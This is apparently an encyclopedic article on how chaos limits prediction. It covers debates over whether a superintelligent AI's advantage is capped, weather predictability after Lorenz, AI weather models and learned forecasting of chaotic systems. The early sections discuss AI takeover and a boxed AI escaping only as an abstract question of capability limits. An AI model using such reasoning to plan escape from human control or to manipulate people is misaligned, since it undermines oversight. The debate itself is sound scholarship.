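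The answer also affects how much computing a simulation would need. Estimates collected by AI Impacts put simulating a brain at between 10¹² and 10¹⁷ calculations per second if modeling whole neurons and their connections is enough. The figure rises to about 10²¹ if the model must include proteins and the fine branches of each neuron, and to 10⁴³ if it must track the random motion of molecules.

Even so, people predict one another tolerably well every day. Heninger and Johnson suggest that this is because some of the relevant brain activity is not chaotic, and some of the chaotic activity has stable statistics. They also point to empathy. Someone who imagines being in another person's position is using a similarly built brain, which may work better than a detailed model built differently. The result is a set of rules of thumb, which they suspect may be the best anyone can do. They suggest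 checking how successful the most capable human brainwashers have been, but had not yet done so.

However, a manipulator does not usually need an exact prediction. A confidence trickster needs victims to hand over their money, and does not need to predict what they will say as they do it. If one approach works on 30 per cent of people and another on 5 per cent, knowing that difference is very useful, and chaos in individual neurons does not prevent anyone from learning it.

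### AI engineers and AI chief executives

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply a similar argument to companies and governments. They assume for the sake of argument that AI systems will one day process information far better than any human can, but claim that this advantage shrinks as plans reach further into the future.

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term or long-term depending on how soon anyone can judge the result. An engineer's bridge design or a programmer's software serves a short-term goal, because people can test it on its own merits before anyone relies on it. A chief executive's ten-year strategy serves a long-term goal, because no one can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. They argue that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

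To support this, they sketch how much forecasting ability helps at different time horizons. Over short periods, sophisticated models beat simple ones by a wide margin. Further ahead, good forecasts require more skill and more data. Beyond some finite horizon the system becomes unpredictable, and the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb that requires only modest ability. They call the sketch a cartoon and do not fit it to data. They also explain in a footnote that they use "chaotic" to mean only that small differences at the start have large effects, not that real organisations meet every formal condition.

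Barak and Edelman imagine two firms. In one, a human chief executive works with AI engineers and AI advisers. In the other, AI systems do everything. An AI adviser would recommend decisions, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, with an explanation people could check. The AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy that nobody could explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that is sound only because there is a good answer to every possible reply. Barak and Edelman think such strategies work in chess because the board holds no surprises, and would be much less useful in a world full of them. They claim only that an AI would have no great competitive advantage in making or carrying out long-term plans, not that it could never do so.

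The formula for the prediction horizon suggests that a forecaster with a smaller initial error has an advantage only during a limited window. Suppose one forecaster starts with an error a thousand times smaller than the tolerance, and a rival starts with an error a billion times smaller. Their horizons are 6.9 and 20.7 Lyapunov times. Both forecasts are useful up to 6.9 Lyapunov times, only the rival's is useful from then until 20.7, and neither is useful after that. The window in which the rival has the advantage lasts about two weeks if the Lyapunov time is a day, and nearly 14 years if it is a year.

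AI Impacts raises a related objection. The length of a plan in years matters less than how chaotic or complex its subject is, and an eclipse is easier to predict a century ahead than a thunderstorm a month ahead. Heninger and Johnson also disagree that long-term decisions require less skill. Finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them is difficult, they argue, and what falls is the benefit of each further increase in intelligence. (Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from Sweden to show that chief executives and politicians are less exceptional in cognitive ability than doctors.)

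Barak and Edelman make a separate argument based on how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, a system tries sequences of actions and adjusts according to the reward it receives. If the reward comes only at the end and every step carries some risk of a dead end, the chance of any useful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a risk of 1 per cent per step, 37 per cent of attempts avoid a dead end for 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 does so for 1,000. This makes long strategies hard to learn, even in a perfectly predictable world. The obstacle is weaker when a trainer can reward progress along the way. Barak and Edelman also wrote when reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games, whereas AI companies now use it routinely to train language models.

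Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without relying on chaos. They compare AI to electricity, and the Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes their essay as a challenge to the idea of AI as an existential threat. They accept that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, where speed counts. But they argue that in many other areas, events are so random that a large part of the error is unavoidable, and people already perform close to the limit. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, quotes this argument at length.

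### Whether an agent can know its own horizon

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that an agent cannot always find out exactly how far ahead it can predict. Knowing this would tell a planner when to stop calculating. His agent has a reasoner, which derives statements from axioms, a predictor, which simulates the environment with finite precision, and an internal model that describes both incompletely. He defines the agent's maximal horizon as the longest time for which its predictions stay within a given error tolerance, whatever the starting state. His main proposition is that the reasoner cannot compute this time for arbitrary deterministic environments with a positive Lyapunov exponent.

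Ganguly calls his argument a proof sketch, and it draws on two results. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if it can express arithmetic and a computer could list its theorems one by one. Ganguly argues that the reasoner would have to determine, for every length of time, whether the simulation is still within the tolerance, and he relates this to Turing's problem. He adds that the agent would have to verify statements about its own workings, because its model also describes the agent itself, and that Gödel's result leaves it with no guarantee that it can.

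This assumes that the agent's reasoning is consistent and follows fixed formal rules. It also assumes that the agent must produce one method that works for every chaotic environment, and that the answer must hold even from the worst starting state. The agent must prove the answer, so a well-founded estimate doesn't count.

Ganguly's sketch is also incomplete. To show that finding the horizon is as hard as Turing's halting problem, he would need a method for turning any program into a chaotic environment whose horizon reveals whether the program stops, and he doesn't give one. Gödel's theorem can't replace this step, because an agent that cannot prove its own consistency may still be able to prove many things about its predictor.

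A further difficulty comes from chaos itself. Turing's problem is hard because a search for the answer may never end. In a chaotic system, however, the error is sure to exceed the tolerance eventually, and Ganguly's own formula gives a time by which it must. An agent that knows the rules of a bounded system can work out the largest possible error after one step, then after two, and stop as soon as this exceeds the tolerance. If the rules are smooth enough for a fine grid of starting states to represent all of them, the search will end, except in the unlikely case that the largest error exactly equals the tolerance. For Lorenz's doubling rule, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

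The search might never end if the agent didn't know whether the system was chaotic. So the argument seems to better support a different conclusion, that no agent can decide for every possible system whether a finite horizon exists. That would have limited practical importance. Weather forecasters learn how far ahead they can predict by comparing old forecasts with what happened, and Ganguly recommends probabilistic or external checks in place of absolute guarantees. He also suggests that the mistakes language models accumulate in long chains of reasoning may be an example of finite prediction limits, but he presents this as an illustration and has not tested it.

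### Room for skill without long forecasts

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects to inferring a limit on skill from a limit on prediction. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) aims to show that chaos limits the skill of an arbitrary intelligence, but its calculation is about a ball that nobody is touching. Branwen points out that the conclusion would have been the same if the calculation had given 120 bounces, or 1,200, instead of 12. Good players trap the ball with a flipper and send it up a ramp that brings it back to them. By his account, professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and they stop mainly because of fatigue.

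AI Impacts accepts that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. So even in Heninger's own example, the unpredictable bounces put no obvious limit on the score. This depends on the machine having flippers and a convenient ramp. A player who had to leave the ball among the three disks could predict its path only up to Heninger's limit, or up to the somewhat longer one that quantum mechanics allows.

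Branwen also gives an extreme case in which prediction is useless. An agent can either collect the largest possible reward or enter a world that is unpredictable even one step ahead. The best policy is to collect the reward every time, which the agent can do perfectly without knowing anything about the chaotic world. No general rule therefore connects how hard an environment is to predict with how well an agent can do in it. An agent may also act on the system as events unfold instead of foreseeing them, and much of the ample-room reading depends on this possibility.

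Another objection is that the low-ceiling argument proves too much. In its simplest form, the argument is that a superintelligence could not achieve much more than people do, because plans require predictions, chaotic systems are everywhere, and nobody can predict them for long. These premises are not specific to superintelligence, so the same reasoning would show that humans could not achieve much more than other apes do. Yet humans have travelled to the Moon and live through the winter in Antarctica. They managed this by finding the parts of the world that are predictable and building on them.

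The argument works only if people have already found nearly everything predictable that is worth finding. That is hard to show, and it would imply that human science and technology are also close to their end, which few people believe. This objection does not refute Heninger and Johnson's narrower claim that certain specific predictions are impossible for anyone, but it does show that the narrower claim implies little about how much an agent could achieve overall.

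*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers Narayanan and Kapoor similarly, using the example of predicting the shape into which a protein folds. Accuracy had levelled off at around 40 per cent before Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent, so the earlier limit came from people's methods rather than from nature. The example is especially relevant to the dispute about chaos. Water molecules constantly jostle a folding protein, and nobody could predict the exact path its atoms will take, but a typical protein ends up in nearly the same shape each time. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without following the path. This single success cannot show that other apparent limits will be overcome.

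An agent can win a contest by doing better than its rivals, even if it doesn't reach the ceiling. A pinball player who had the best human's skill but never got tired or distracted would win almost every tournament, without predicting any more bounces. Heninger and Johnson concede much of this. They think Barak and Edelman are probably wrong that humans with the help of narrow AI could compete effectively with a superintelligence. They write that people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. In their view, Barak and Edelman's argument shows that the gap in ability may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

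A sensible planner would also avoid relying on anything it could not predict. Nobody knows months ahead where a hurricane will strike, but as Branwen notes, a government can reduce the damage decades in advance by changing the taxes and insurance rules that encourage people to build on the coast. An agent can also prepare several independent ways of reaching the same goal. If twenty independent attempts each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 88 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the twenty-link chain.

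AI Impacts similarly observes that intelligent beings of any kind have a reason to reduce the chaos around them, since this makes their plans easier to carry out. Engineers put heavy objects on rails, and planned forests, farms and cities tend to be less complex than unplanned ones. Heninger and Johnson therefore warn that their argument may be weaker than it first appears. It is hard to prove that large systems are chaotic, and not every chaotic system is truly unpredictable, since people can sometimes engineer the chaos away and, in some systems, choose which chaotic pattern will occur.

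Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts the limit on forecasting in full and still expects enormous gains elsewhere. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggests asking of any task how much being smarter helps and over what period. He lists chaos among the things that limit the value of intelligence, alongside the speed of physical experiments, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics. He writes that even an incredibly powerful AI could generally predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies under gravity, only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.

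Yet he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. He thinks that enough talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast as now. His examples are mostly techniques for measuring or altering living things, such as gene editing, which helped biologists because they no longer had to untangle all the complexity of a cell. His guess about biology does not conflict with the logarithmic law, but he says that he could easily be wrong, and his company sells AI.

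### Where the two readings part

Each side can accept the other's best examples. The boxed AI's chain of events probably would fail, and the pinball professional does keep the ball in play. The two sides disagree about five more specific questions.

- Does extra precision keep paying? On the low-ceiling reading, each further step costs ten times more and soon reaches the noise floor. On the ample-room reading, a few more Lyapunov times may be worth almost any price to an agent whose rivals don't have them.
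- How much would better models help? In Heninger's pinball the rules are already known, so a better theory adds nothing. In biology or economics nobody knows the rules nearly as well, and a more intelligent agent might remove a great deal of model error. It might also find regularities that don't depend on following the system in detail.
- What can an agent select by simulation? If the simulated futures of two plans differ only through amplified errors, choosing the better-looking one is no better than tossing a coin. If one plan leads to good results in most of the simulations and the other in few, the agent has learned something useful, even though it can't tell which of these futures will happen.
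- Can an agent reach distant goals by measuring and planning again as it goes? Those who see ample room think that it usually can. Those who see a low ceiling can point to goals that depend on a choice made now, whose effects will appear only after the horizon and which nobody can correct later.
- Are human affairs chaotic in the sense that matters? Barak and Edelman use the word loosely and give no rate at which errors about a company or a country grow. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that markets involve some chaos, but they note how hard it is to prove this of any system with so many parts. Without such a rate, the formula gives no horizon for a business strategy or a political campaign.

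## Whether better observation can lengthen weather forecasts without end

Weather is the best test of how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted, because forecasters publish predictions every day and can check them against what happened. Under the logarithmic law, they could extend their forecasts without end, although each extra day would require much more precise measurements of the atmosphere. Edward Lorenz came to think the limit was stricter. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposes that in some fluids, two states that start almost alike become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time. Palmer quotes the abstract as adding that this time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

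Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963 follows the logarithmic law and so has no such limit. In the fluids of the 1969 paper, the forecast horizon can exceed the limit only if the initial error is exactly zero. Palmer, Döring and Seregin argue in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that Lorenz meant "the butterfly effect" to describe this absolute limit rather than the ordinary sensitivity of simple chaotic systems to initial conditions.

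### Why finer measurements add less and less time

As in other turbulent fluids, errors in the atmosphere grow fastest in the smallest eddies and then spread to larger ones, up to cyclones a thousand kilometres wide. In his 1972 talk, Lorenz said that errors in a cyclone's position and strength double about every three days, while errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the turbulence inside clouds faster still.

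Suppose meteorologists can measure every eddy above a certain size, and new instruments let them measure eddies half as large. They can then forecast further ahead by roughly the time an error takes to spread from the newly measured eddies to the next size up. That is about one *turnover time*, the time an eddy of that size takes to go round once. Smaller eddies turn over faster, so the next halving adds less time.

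How much less depends on the *energy spectrum*, E(k), which describes how the wind's kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. The wavenumber k is large for small eddies, and halving an eddy's size doubles it. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give a short derivation. If the turnover time depends only on k and E(k), it must be proportional to

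1/√(k³E(k))

because no other combination of the two has the units of time. In the small-scale motions of the atmosphere, E(k) is roughly proportional to k^(−5/3). Then k³E(k) is proportional to k^(4/3), and the turnover time to k^(−2/3). Each halving of the eddy's size therefore multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

If the largest eddies have a turnover time τ, an error confined to infinitely small eddies reaches them after

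τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = τ/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7τ

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total. But if the spectrum is steeper, with E(k) proportional to k^(−3), then k³E(k) is the same at every size, so all eddies take equally long to turn over and every halving adds another τ. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the largest eddy and the smallest measured one, so the logarithmic law applies again.

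| Size of the eddies where the error starts, relative to the largest | Horizon with a −5/3 spectrum | Horizon with a −3 spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00τ | 1τ |
| 1/2 | 1.63τ | 2τ |
| 1/4 | 2.03τ | 3τ |
| 1/8 | 2.28τ | 4τ |
| 1/32 | 2.53τ | 6τ |
| 1/1,024 | 2.69τ | 11τ |
| Infinitely small | 2.70τ | no limit |

If the largest eddies took five days to turn over, the −5/3 spectrum would limit forecasts to 13.5 days. Measuring eddies down to a thousandth of the largest size would extend forecasts to two hours short of that limit.

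This agrees with Aurell and colleagues, who found that an error twice as large grows at a quarter of the rate. With a −5/3 spectrum, an eddy's wind speed rises with the cube root of its size. A wind-speed error twice as large therefore belongs to eddies eight times the size, which take four times as long (8^(2/3)) to turn over.

Palmer explains the same process through the grid of a weather model. The best global models divide the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and treat the air inside each box as uniform. This false assumption introduces errors even when the observations are perfect. Suppose a model gives good forecasts for seven days, and a bigger computer then halves the width of the boxes. If errors grow twice as fast in the eddies the model can now represent as in the smallest ones it could represent before, the forecast gains three and a half days. The next halving adds less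 than two days, and infinitely many halvings bring the total to 14. (Palmer uses a factor of one half for simplicity. The −5/3 spectrum gives 0.63, which would bring the total to about 19 days.) He calls this a singular limit because the horizon approaches 14 days as the error shrinks towards zero, although a forecast with no error at all could run for ever.

The slope of the real atmosphere's spectrum varies with scale. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008), the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it applied the −5/3 spectrum to large weather systems, where theory and observation both favour −3. Lorenz also used equations for a two-dimensional fluid, but Leung and colleagues credit Rotunno and Snyder with showing that the slope of the spectrum matters far more than the type of fluid motion.

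If the energy spectrum is steep for large eddies and shallower for small ones, the limit is longer but still finite. Suppose that eddies 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 km wide all have the turnover time τ, and that each further halving of width multiplies the turnover time by 0.63. The turnover times then add up to 5.7τ. The limit would disappear only if the steep slope continued down to the smallest eddies, which it does not do in the atmosphere.

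### What mathematicians have proved

Lorenz calculated his limit with a simplified model, so it is not a theorem. He found that the turnover time shrank with the 2/3 power of eddy size for a −5/3 spectrum and with the 1/3 power for a −7/3 spectrum. From these two results he extrapolated that the power would be zero for a −3 spectrum, which would mean no limit. When Leung and colleagues tested this extrapolation, Lorenz's model gave a power of 0.05 for the −3 spectrum, and direct simulations of a two-dimensional fluid gave 0.24. If those powers held at every size, the horizon would still be finite, at about 29τ for Lorenz's model and 6.5τ for the simulations. Leung and colleagues could not explain the disagreement with Lorenz and left the question open.

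Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved a result that seems at first to contradict Lorenz. In the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, the error at any future time T is at most the initial error multiplied by a finite number L(T). A small enough initial error therefore keeps the error at time T as small as forecasters want, whatever the slope of the spectrum.

Leung and colleagues reconcile the two results by examining the size of L(T), which grows exponentially with the sum of the squared differences in velocity between neighbouring points of the fluid. When the spectrum is shallower than −3, most of that sum comes from the smallest eddies. As a model includes smaller eddies, L(T) therefore grows exponentially, while the error shrinks only as a power of their size. The guarantee becomes useful only when the model includes eddies so small that the fluid's viscosity, its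 internal friction, smooths them away. Weather models fall short of this by at least seven or eight orders of magnitude, so a model with a 10 km grid would need boxes a millimetre wide or less.

Leung and colleagues conclude that the atmosphere's predictability horizon is finite in practice even if it isn't in principle. However, L(T) is only an upper bound on error growth, so an enormous L(T) does not prove that errors really grow that fast. The evidence that they do still comes from simulations.

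Nobody has proved either answer for three-dimensional fluids. Palmer relates the question to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, which asks whether the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations always have smooth, unique solutions. One theoretical dissent is *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), which used equations for a two-dimensional fluid without friction and found that interactions among very many eddies can make the largest motions more predictable.

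The two-week figure has an even less rigorous origin. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guaranteeing that predictability is eventually lost does not show how quickly this happens. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model and extrapolated from there. Lorenz's 1969 model, which used a different method, gave slightly over two weeks. The agreement is only partly reassuring because both models were very crude.

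### How far forecasts reach, and what better data would add

Meteorologists usually score a forecast by its *anomaly correlation*. They subtract the average weather for the date from both the forecast and the observed weather, then calculate how closely the two remaining patterns match. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one with no skill beyond the average scores about 0. By convention, a forecast counts as useful as long as it scores at least 0.6. They normally compare the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 km up, because the winds there steer the weather below.

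By this measure, the best single forecasts stay useful for nine or ten days. Forecasters have gained roughly one day per decade since the 1980s, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. The logarithmic law and Lorenz's finite limit both predict this steady progress for now, so it does not show whether a barrier exists. According to Selz and Craig (2023), errors in current estimates of the starting state are mostly large enough to grow at a single exponential rate on all scales. The fast growth of tiny errors would dominate only if forecasters cut their initial error to 10 to 20 per cent of its present size.

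To find out what happens below that level, researchers use *twin experiments*. They run the same model twice from almost identical states, treat one run as the truth, and measure how long the other resembles it. Lorenz (1982) noted that most estimates of the atmosphere's horizon come from such comparisons. The method removes model error because the "true" weather follows exactly the same rules as the forecast.

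Vonich and Hakim summarise the main modern results. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting today's initial error tenfold would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Falko Judt ran twin experiments with a model detailed enough to simulate storm clouds directly. The errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

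In Zhang's study, a tenfold improvement adds about five days to today's nine or ten. If the logarithmic law continued to hold, each further tenfold improvement would add another five. But if Judt's 17 days is close to the true limit, all later improvements together would add only about two. That figure is very rough, because the two studies used different models and different criteria. Still, a forecaster with almost perfect instruments might gain little over one whose instruments were only ten times better than ours.

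The fast growth comes mainly from storm clouds. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes three stages. First, tiny errors grow in rising, condensing air until, within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds no longer match between simulations. Waves then carry the differences away from the storms. In the third stage, the differences grow through larger and larger weather systems, and after about two weeks even planet-sized patterns are unpredictable. Today's forecasts skip the first two stages because they start with substantial errors in the large systems.

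Durran and Gingrich (2014) doubt that the smallest eddies matter much in practice. They compared a modified version of Lorenz's model with detailed simulations of two winter storms, and found that errors on the largest scales dominated. With a −5/3 spectrum, eddies a thousand times wider have a hundred times the energy, so a 1 per cent error in their energy is as large as the error from knowing nothing about the small ones. For the time being, forecasters have more to gain from reducing slight errors in the large systems than from observing the smallest eddies.

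Forecasters can also forecast probabilities instead of a single outcome. An *ensemble* is a set of simulations, typically about 50, that start from slightly different states. The faster the simulations spread apart, the less predictable the weather is. Palmer describes how relief agencies now set a probability threshold in advance, and send food, medicine and shelter before a storm arrives if the ensemble's probability for the storm reaches it. Vonich and Hakim cite Buizza and Leutbecher's estimate that ensemble forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days, because averaging many simulations removes much of the random error.

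### AI models in which small errors grow too slowly

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten physics-based weather models on many standard scores. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. A network learns to predict the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, and makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

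Selz and Craig tested whether one such network, Pangu-Weather, shows the butterfly effect by comparing it with ICON, a physics-based model of the German Weather Service. They ran both models in ensembles of five for three days from 26 June 2021, when there were many storms over North America. One set of ensembles started with errors of today's size, and the other with errors a thousand times smaller. They measured how far the forecasts diverged by *difference kinetic energy*, the variance of the winds across an ensemble.

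With errors of today's size, the models behaved similarly, and after 72 hours the variance in Pangu-Weather was about half that in ICON. With the tiny errors, ICON's variance shot up in the first few hours and slowed to the normal rate after about two days. In Pangu-Weather it grew at almost the same slow rate as before, and after 72 hours it was five orders of magnitude too small. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, forecasters could extend the horizon for as long as they could improve their measurements. (The ICON run with the finest grid took 1.3 million processor-hours and each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16, which explains why there was only one test date.)

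In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig repeated the test with six AI models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. Some showed no fast error growth. In others, errors did grow fast, but the growth came from numerical noise rather than simulated storms, and in some models it depended on the type of processor used. The size and design of the network made little difference, so Selz and Craig suspect the training data is the cause. Palmer proposed in 2024 that the training data already contains errors in the smallest motions that are about as large as they can get, so it has no examples of small errors growing at those scales.

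In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation that also accounts for the networks' accuracy. Because training data leave out small, fast motions, a network can learn their average effect on large weather systems without learning how they amplify errors. They tested this on a simple artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 copies of the same network on different parts of the data. The copy trained on all the data reproduced the fast growth of tiny errors. The copy trained on only the slow variables at long intervals did not, and its forecasts were about seven times more accurate.

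They then ran the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version showed something like the butterfly effect but was useful for only 2.0 days. The 1-hour result is harder to interpret because that version takes 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each step. Its designers intended it only to fill in the hours between longer steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that it produces unrealistic small-scale motion and do not claim that it shows the real butterfly effect.

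A similar network trained to run the weather backwards from today stayed useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward version. This is nearly impossible for a physics-based model, because running friction backwards makes small errors grow very quickly. The network's success suggests that it has learned a smoother, more reversible system than the atmosphere.

Pangu-Weather also shows why a long predictability horizon inside a model proves little about the horizon for the real atmosphere. Small errors inside the model grow so slowly that its simulated weather seems predictable without limit, but its forecasts of actual weather stop being useful after 9.3 days. The storms and eddies it leaves out still affect the atmosphere, and for the forecaster they act like the continual small disturbances that create a noise floor.

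Newer AI systems produce whole ensembles of forecasts. To test whether these spread out realistically, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of the systems with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They used the Centre's own AIFS-ENS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM, running 50 five-day simulations with each from the same date in June 2021. For patterns 4,000 km wide or more, the simulations from all four systems spread apart at a realistic rate after about 12 hours. In all four, the largest differences between simulations also moved to larger scales over time, as Lorenz's theory predicts.

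Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI systems poorly reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. Their evidence is strongest for NeuralGCM, whose spread at a scale of 400 km began more than ten times too small and did not catch up. The other three started with about as much spread at that scale as the physics-based ensemble, which left no room for fast growth. These three had a different fault, which was that they did not move energy from small eddies to large ones as the physics-based model did.

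*Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article on a separate test of GenCast, makes a similar distinction. It calls GenCast's performance on standard scores a real advance, but quotes Jin-Ho Yoon, one of the researchers, as saying that the variety within AI ensembles is not "grounded in physical law". The ensembles are still useful today, while initial errors are large. *AI meets its match* (Sidik, 2023) points out that measurement errors currently limit forecasts far more than the butterfly effect does. But researchers can't use these systems to find out how much an almost perfect measurement would help.

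### Skill beyond thirty days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim draw the opposite conclusion from a different experiment. They asked whether there is any starting state from which an AI model would predict the real weather far beyond two weeks. They ran a forecast from the ERA5 record using a version of GraphCast with grid boxes one degree (about 110 km) wide. They then compared the forecast with what happened, calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made those changes and ran it again. They began with the first two days of weather and extended the period by three days at a time.

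They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and adjusted the initial conditions each time to fit the following 14 days. At day 10, the mean squared error was on average 86 per cent lower than in the ordinary forecast, and always at least 77 per cent lower. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. The anomaly correlation then stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and the improvement remained statistically significant until day 33.

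The adjustments were no larger than typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and on average they strengthened air circulation in the tropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable for at least this long, and that small, fast-growing errors may affect them only weakly. If so, the lack of a butterfly effect in AI models would not necessarily be a defect.

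However, the method uses the future weather to choose the starting state. GraphCast is chaotic too, and small differences between two of its runs double about once a day. Over 20 days, a change at the start grows about a millionfold, so tiny adjustments can steer the simulation towards the recorded weather. Ordinary computer precision was insufficient beyond 14 days because the adjustments had to be so fine. In the longer experiment, the researchers fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather, and the useful range of 27.5 days lies entirely within that period.

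The shorter experiment allows a fairer test because the researchers used no data after day 14. Errors then grew at the rate seen in ordinary forecasts, and the advantage disappeared around day 30. It had lasted about 16 days past the last data used, which is close to the conventional limit.

If the adjusted states were simply closer to the truth, they should help any good model, so Vonich and Hakim also gave them to Pangu-Weather. The states reduced its error at day 4 by 21 per cent on average, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, and made some forecasts worse. Part of the shortfall may have a technical cause. For example, GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart, and Pangu-Weather can use only one of them. Still, Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments partly compensate for GraphCast's faults.

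They describe their result as proof that such starting states exist, but acknowledge that nobody knows how to find them in real time. Lorenz's limit doesn't rule them out, since it applies to starting states found by measurement, which are never exact. It is unclear how a model that leaves out everything smaller than 110 km can follow the atmosphere for four weeks. Either the small motions matter less than Lorenz thought, or the adjustments to the starting states compensated for their effects in advance. Tests in several independent models, using starting states chosen without later data, would help decide between these explanations.

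### Why seasonal and climate forecasts survive

Nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day three months from now, but meteorologists can sometimes predict that a season will be warmer or wetter than usual. Leung and colleagues attribute most of the skill beyond the two-week limit to forecasting averages over longer periods and to parts of the climate system that change slowly.

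The ocean is the most important slow part. Its top three metres can store about as much heat as the entire atmosphere, so an unusually warm area of sea can last for months. During an El Niño, warm water in the tropical Pacific shifts rainfall and winds around the world. This changes how often each kind of weather occurs, although it does not determine the weather on any one day. Forecasters can therefore use the warm water to improve on the usual baseline forecast.

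Averaging makes such a shift easier to detect. Suppose that daily temperatures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 4°C, and that warm seas raise the average for a season by 1°C. The chance that a single day is warmer than usual rises only from 50 to 60 per cent. If weather patterns last about five days, a 90-day season contains about 18 independent patterns, so the standard deviation of the seasonal average is 4°C divided by √18, or about 0.9°C. The chance that the season is warmer than usual is then about 86 per cent.

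Seasonal forecasts also have a horizon, because the ocean's currents and temperatures are hard to predict far ahead. Climate projections avoid this problem because they depend even less on the starting state. They estimate how the long-run statistics of the weather will change if something outside the weather changes, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Similarly, anyone can predict that London will be warmer next July than next January, because the tilt of the Earth's axis determines how much sunlight the city gets in each season.

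Model error is therefore the main danger for climate projections, and a mistake in a model's rules can distort the statistics however well researchers know today's weather. Palmer argues that many climate models go wrong by using fixed formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than their grid boxes. The same large-scale conditions can occur with many different arrangements of small eddies, so he recommends adding random variation, as most weather models already do.

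AI models may have more trouble with climate than with weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that omitting small, fast motions helps a network predict the next several days but could harm projections over decades. They note that simple data-driven models with missing variables fail to reproduce how a system responds when outside conditions change, and a climate projection has to estimate that response.

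## How far trained models can forecast chaotic systems

Meteorologists know most of the equations that govern the atmosphere. For many other chaotic systems, nobody has equations good enough to forecast with, so forecasters have to learn the rules from past measurements. Researchers have tested how far ahead models trained this way can predict, mostly on simulated systems whose true future they can compute.

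Like the AI weather models, a typical learned model makes a long forecast by using each short prediction as the starting point for the next. *Learning to Predict Chaos* (Vejendla, 2025) treats the model's one-step error as the initial error in the usual formula for the horizon. Halving the one-step error therefore extends the horizon by about 0.69 Lyapunov times, whatever the model's design.

### Horizons in Lyapunov times

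Researchers usually report these horizons in Lyapunov times, because a horizon in seconds would mostly reflect how fast the system runs. A method that forecasts a circuit for a millisecond may be better than one that forecasts an asteroid for a year. *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) also uses this unit in its history of the field. The last column below uses the formula to show how small the error would have to be, relative to the tolerance, to reach each horizon.

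| Result | Horizon in Lyapunov times | Error needed, as a share of the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Target of a forecasting competition in 1991 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Typical before large machine-learning models | 5 | 1/150 |
| Reported for single systems before Gilpin's study | 10 | 1/22,000 |
| Average of the best models in Gilpin's study | 14 | 1/1,200,000 |
| One of Gilpin's longest forecasts | 22 | 1/3,600,000,000 |

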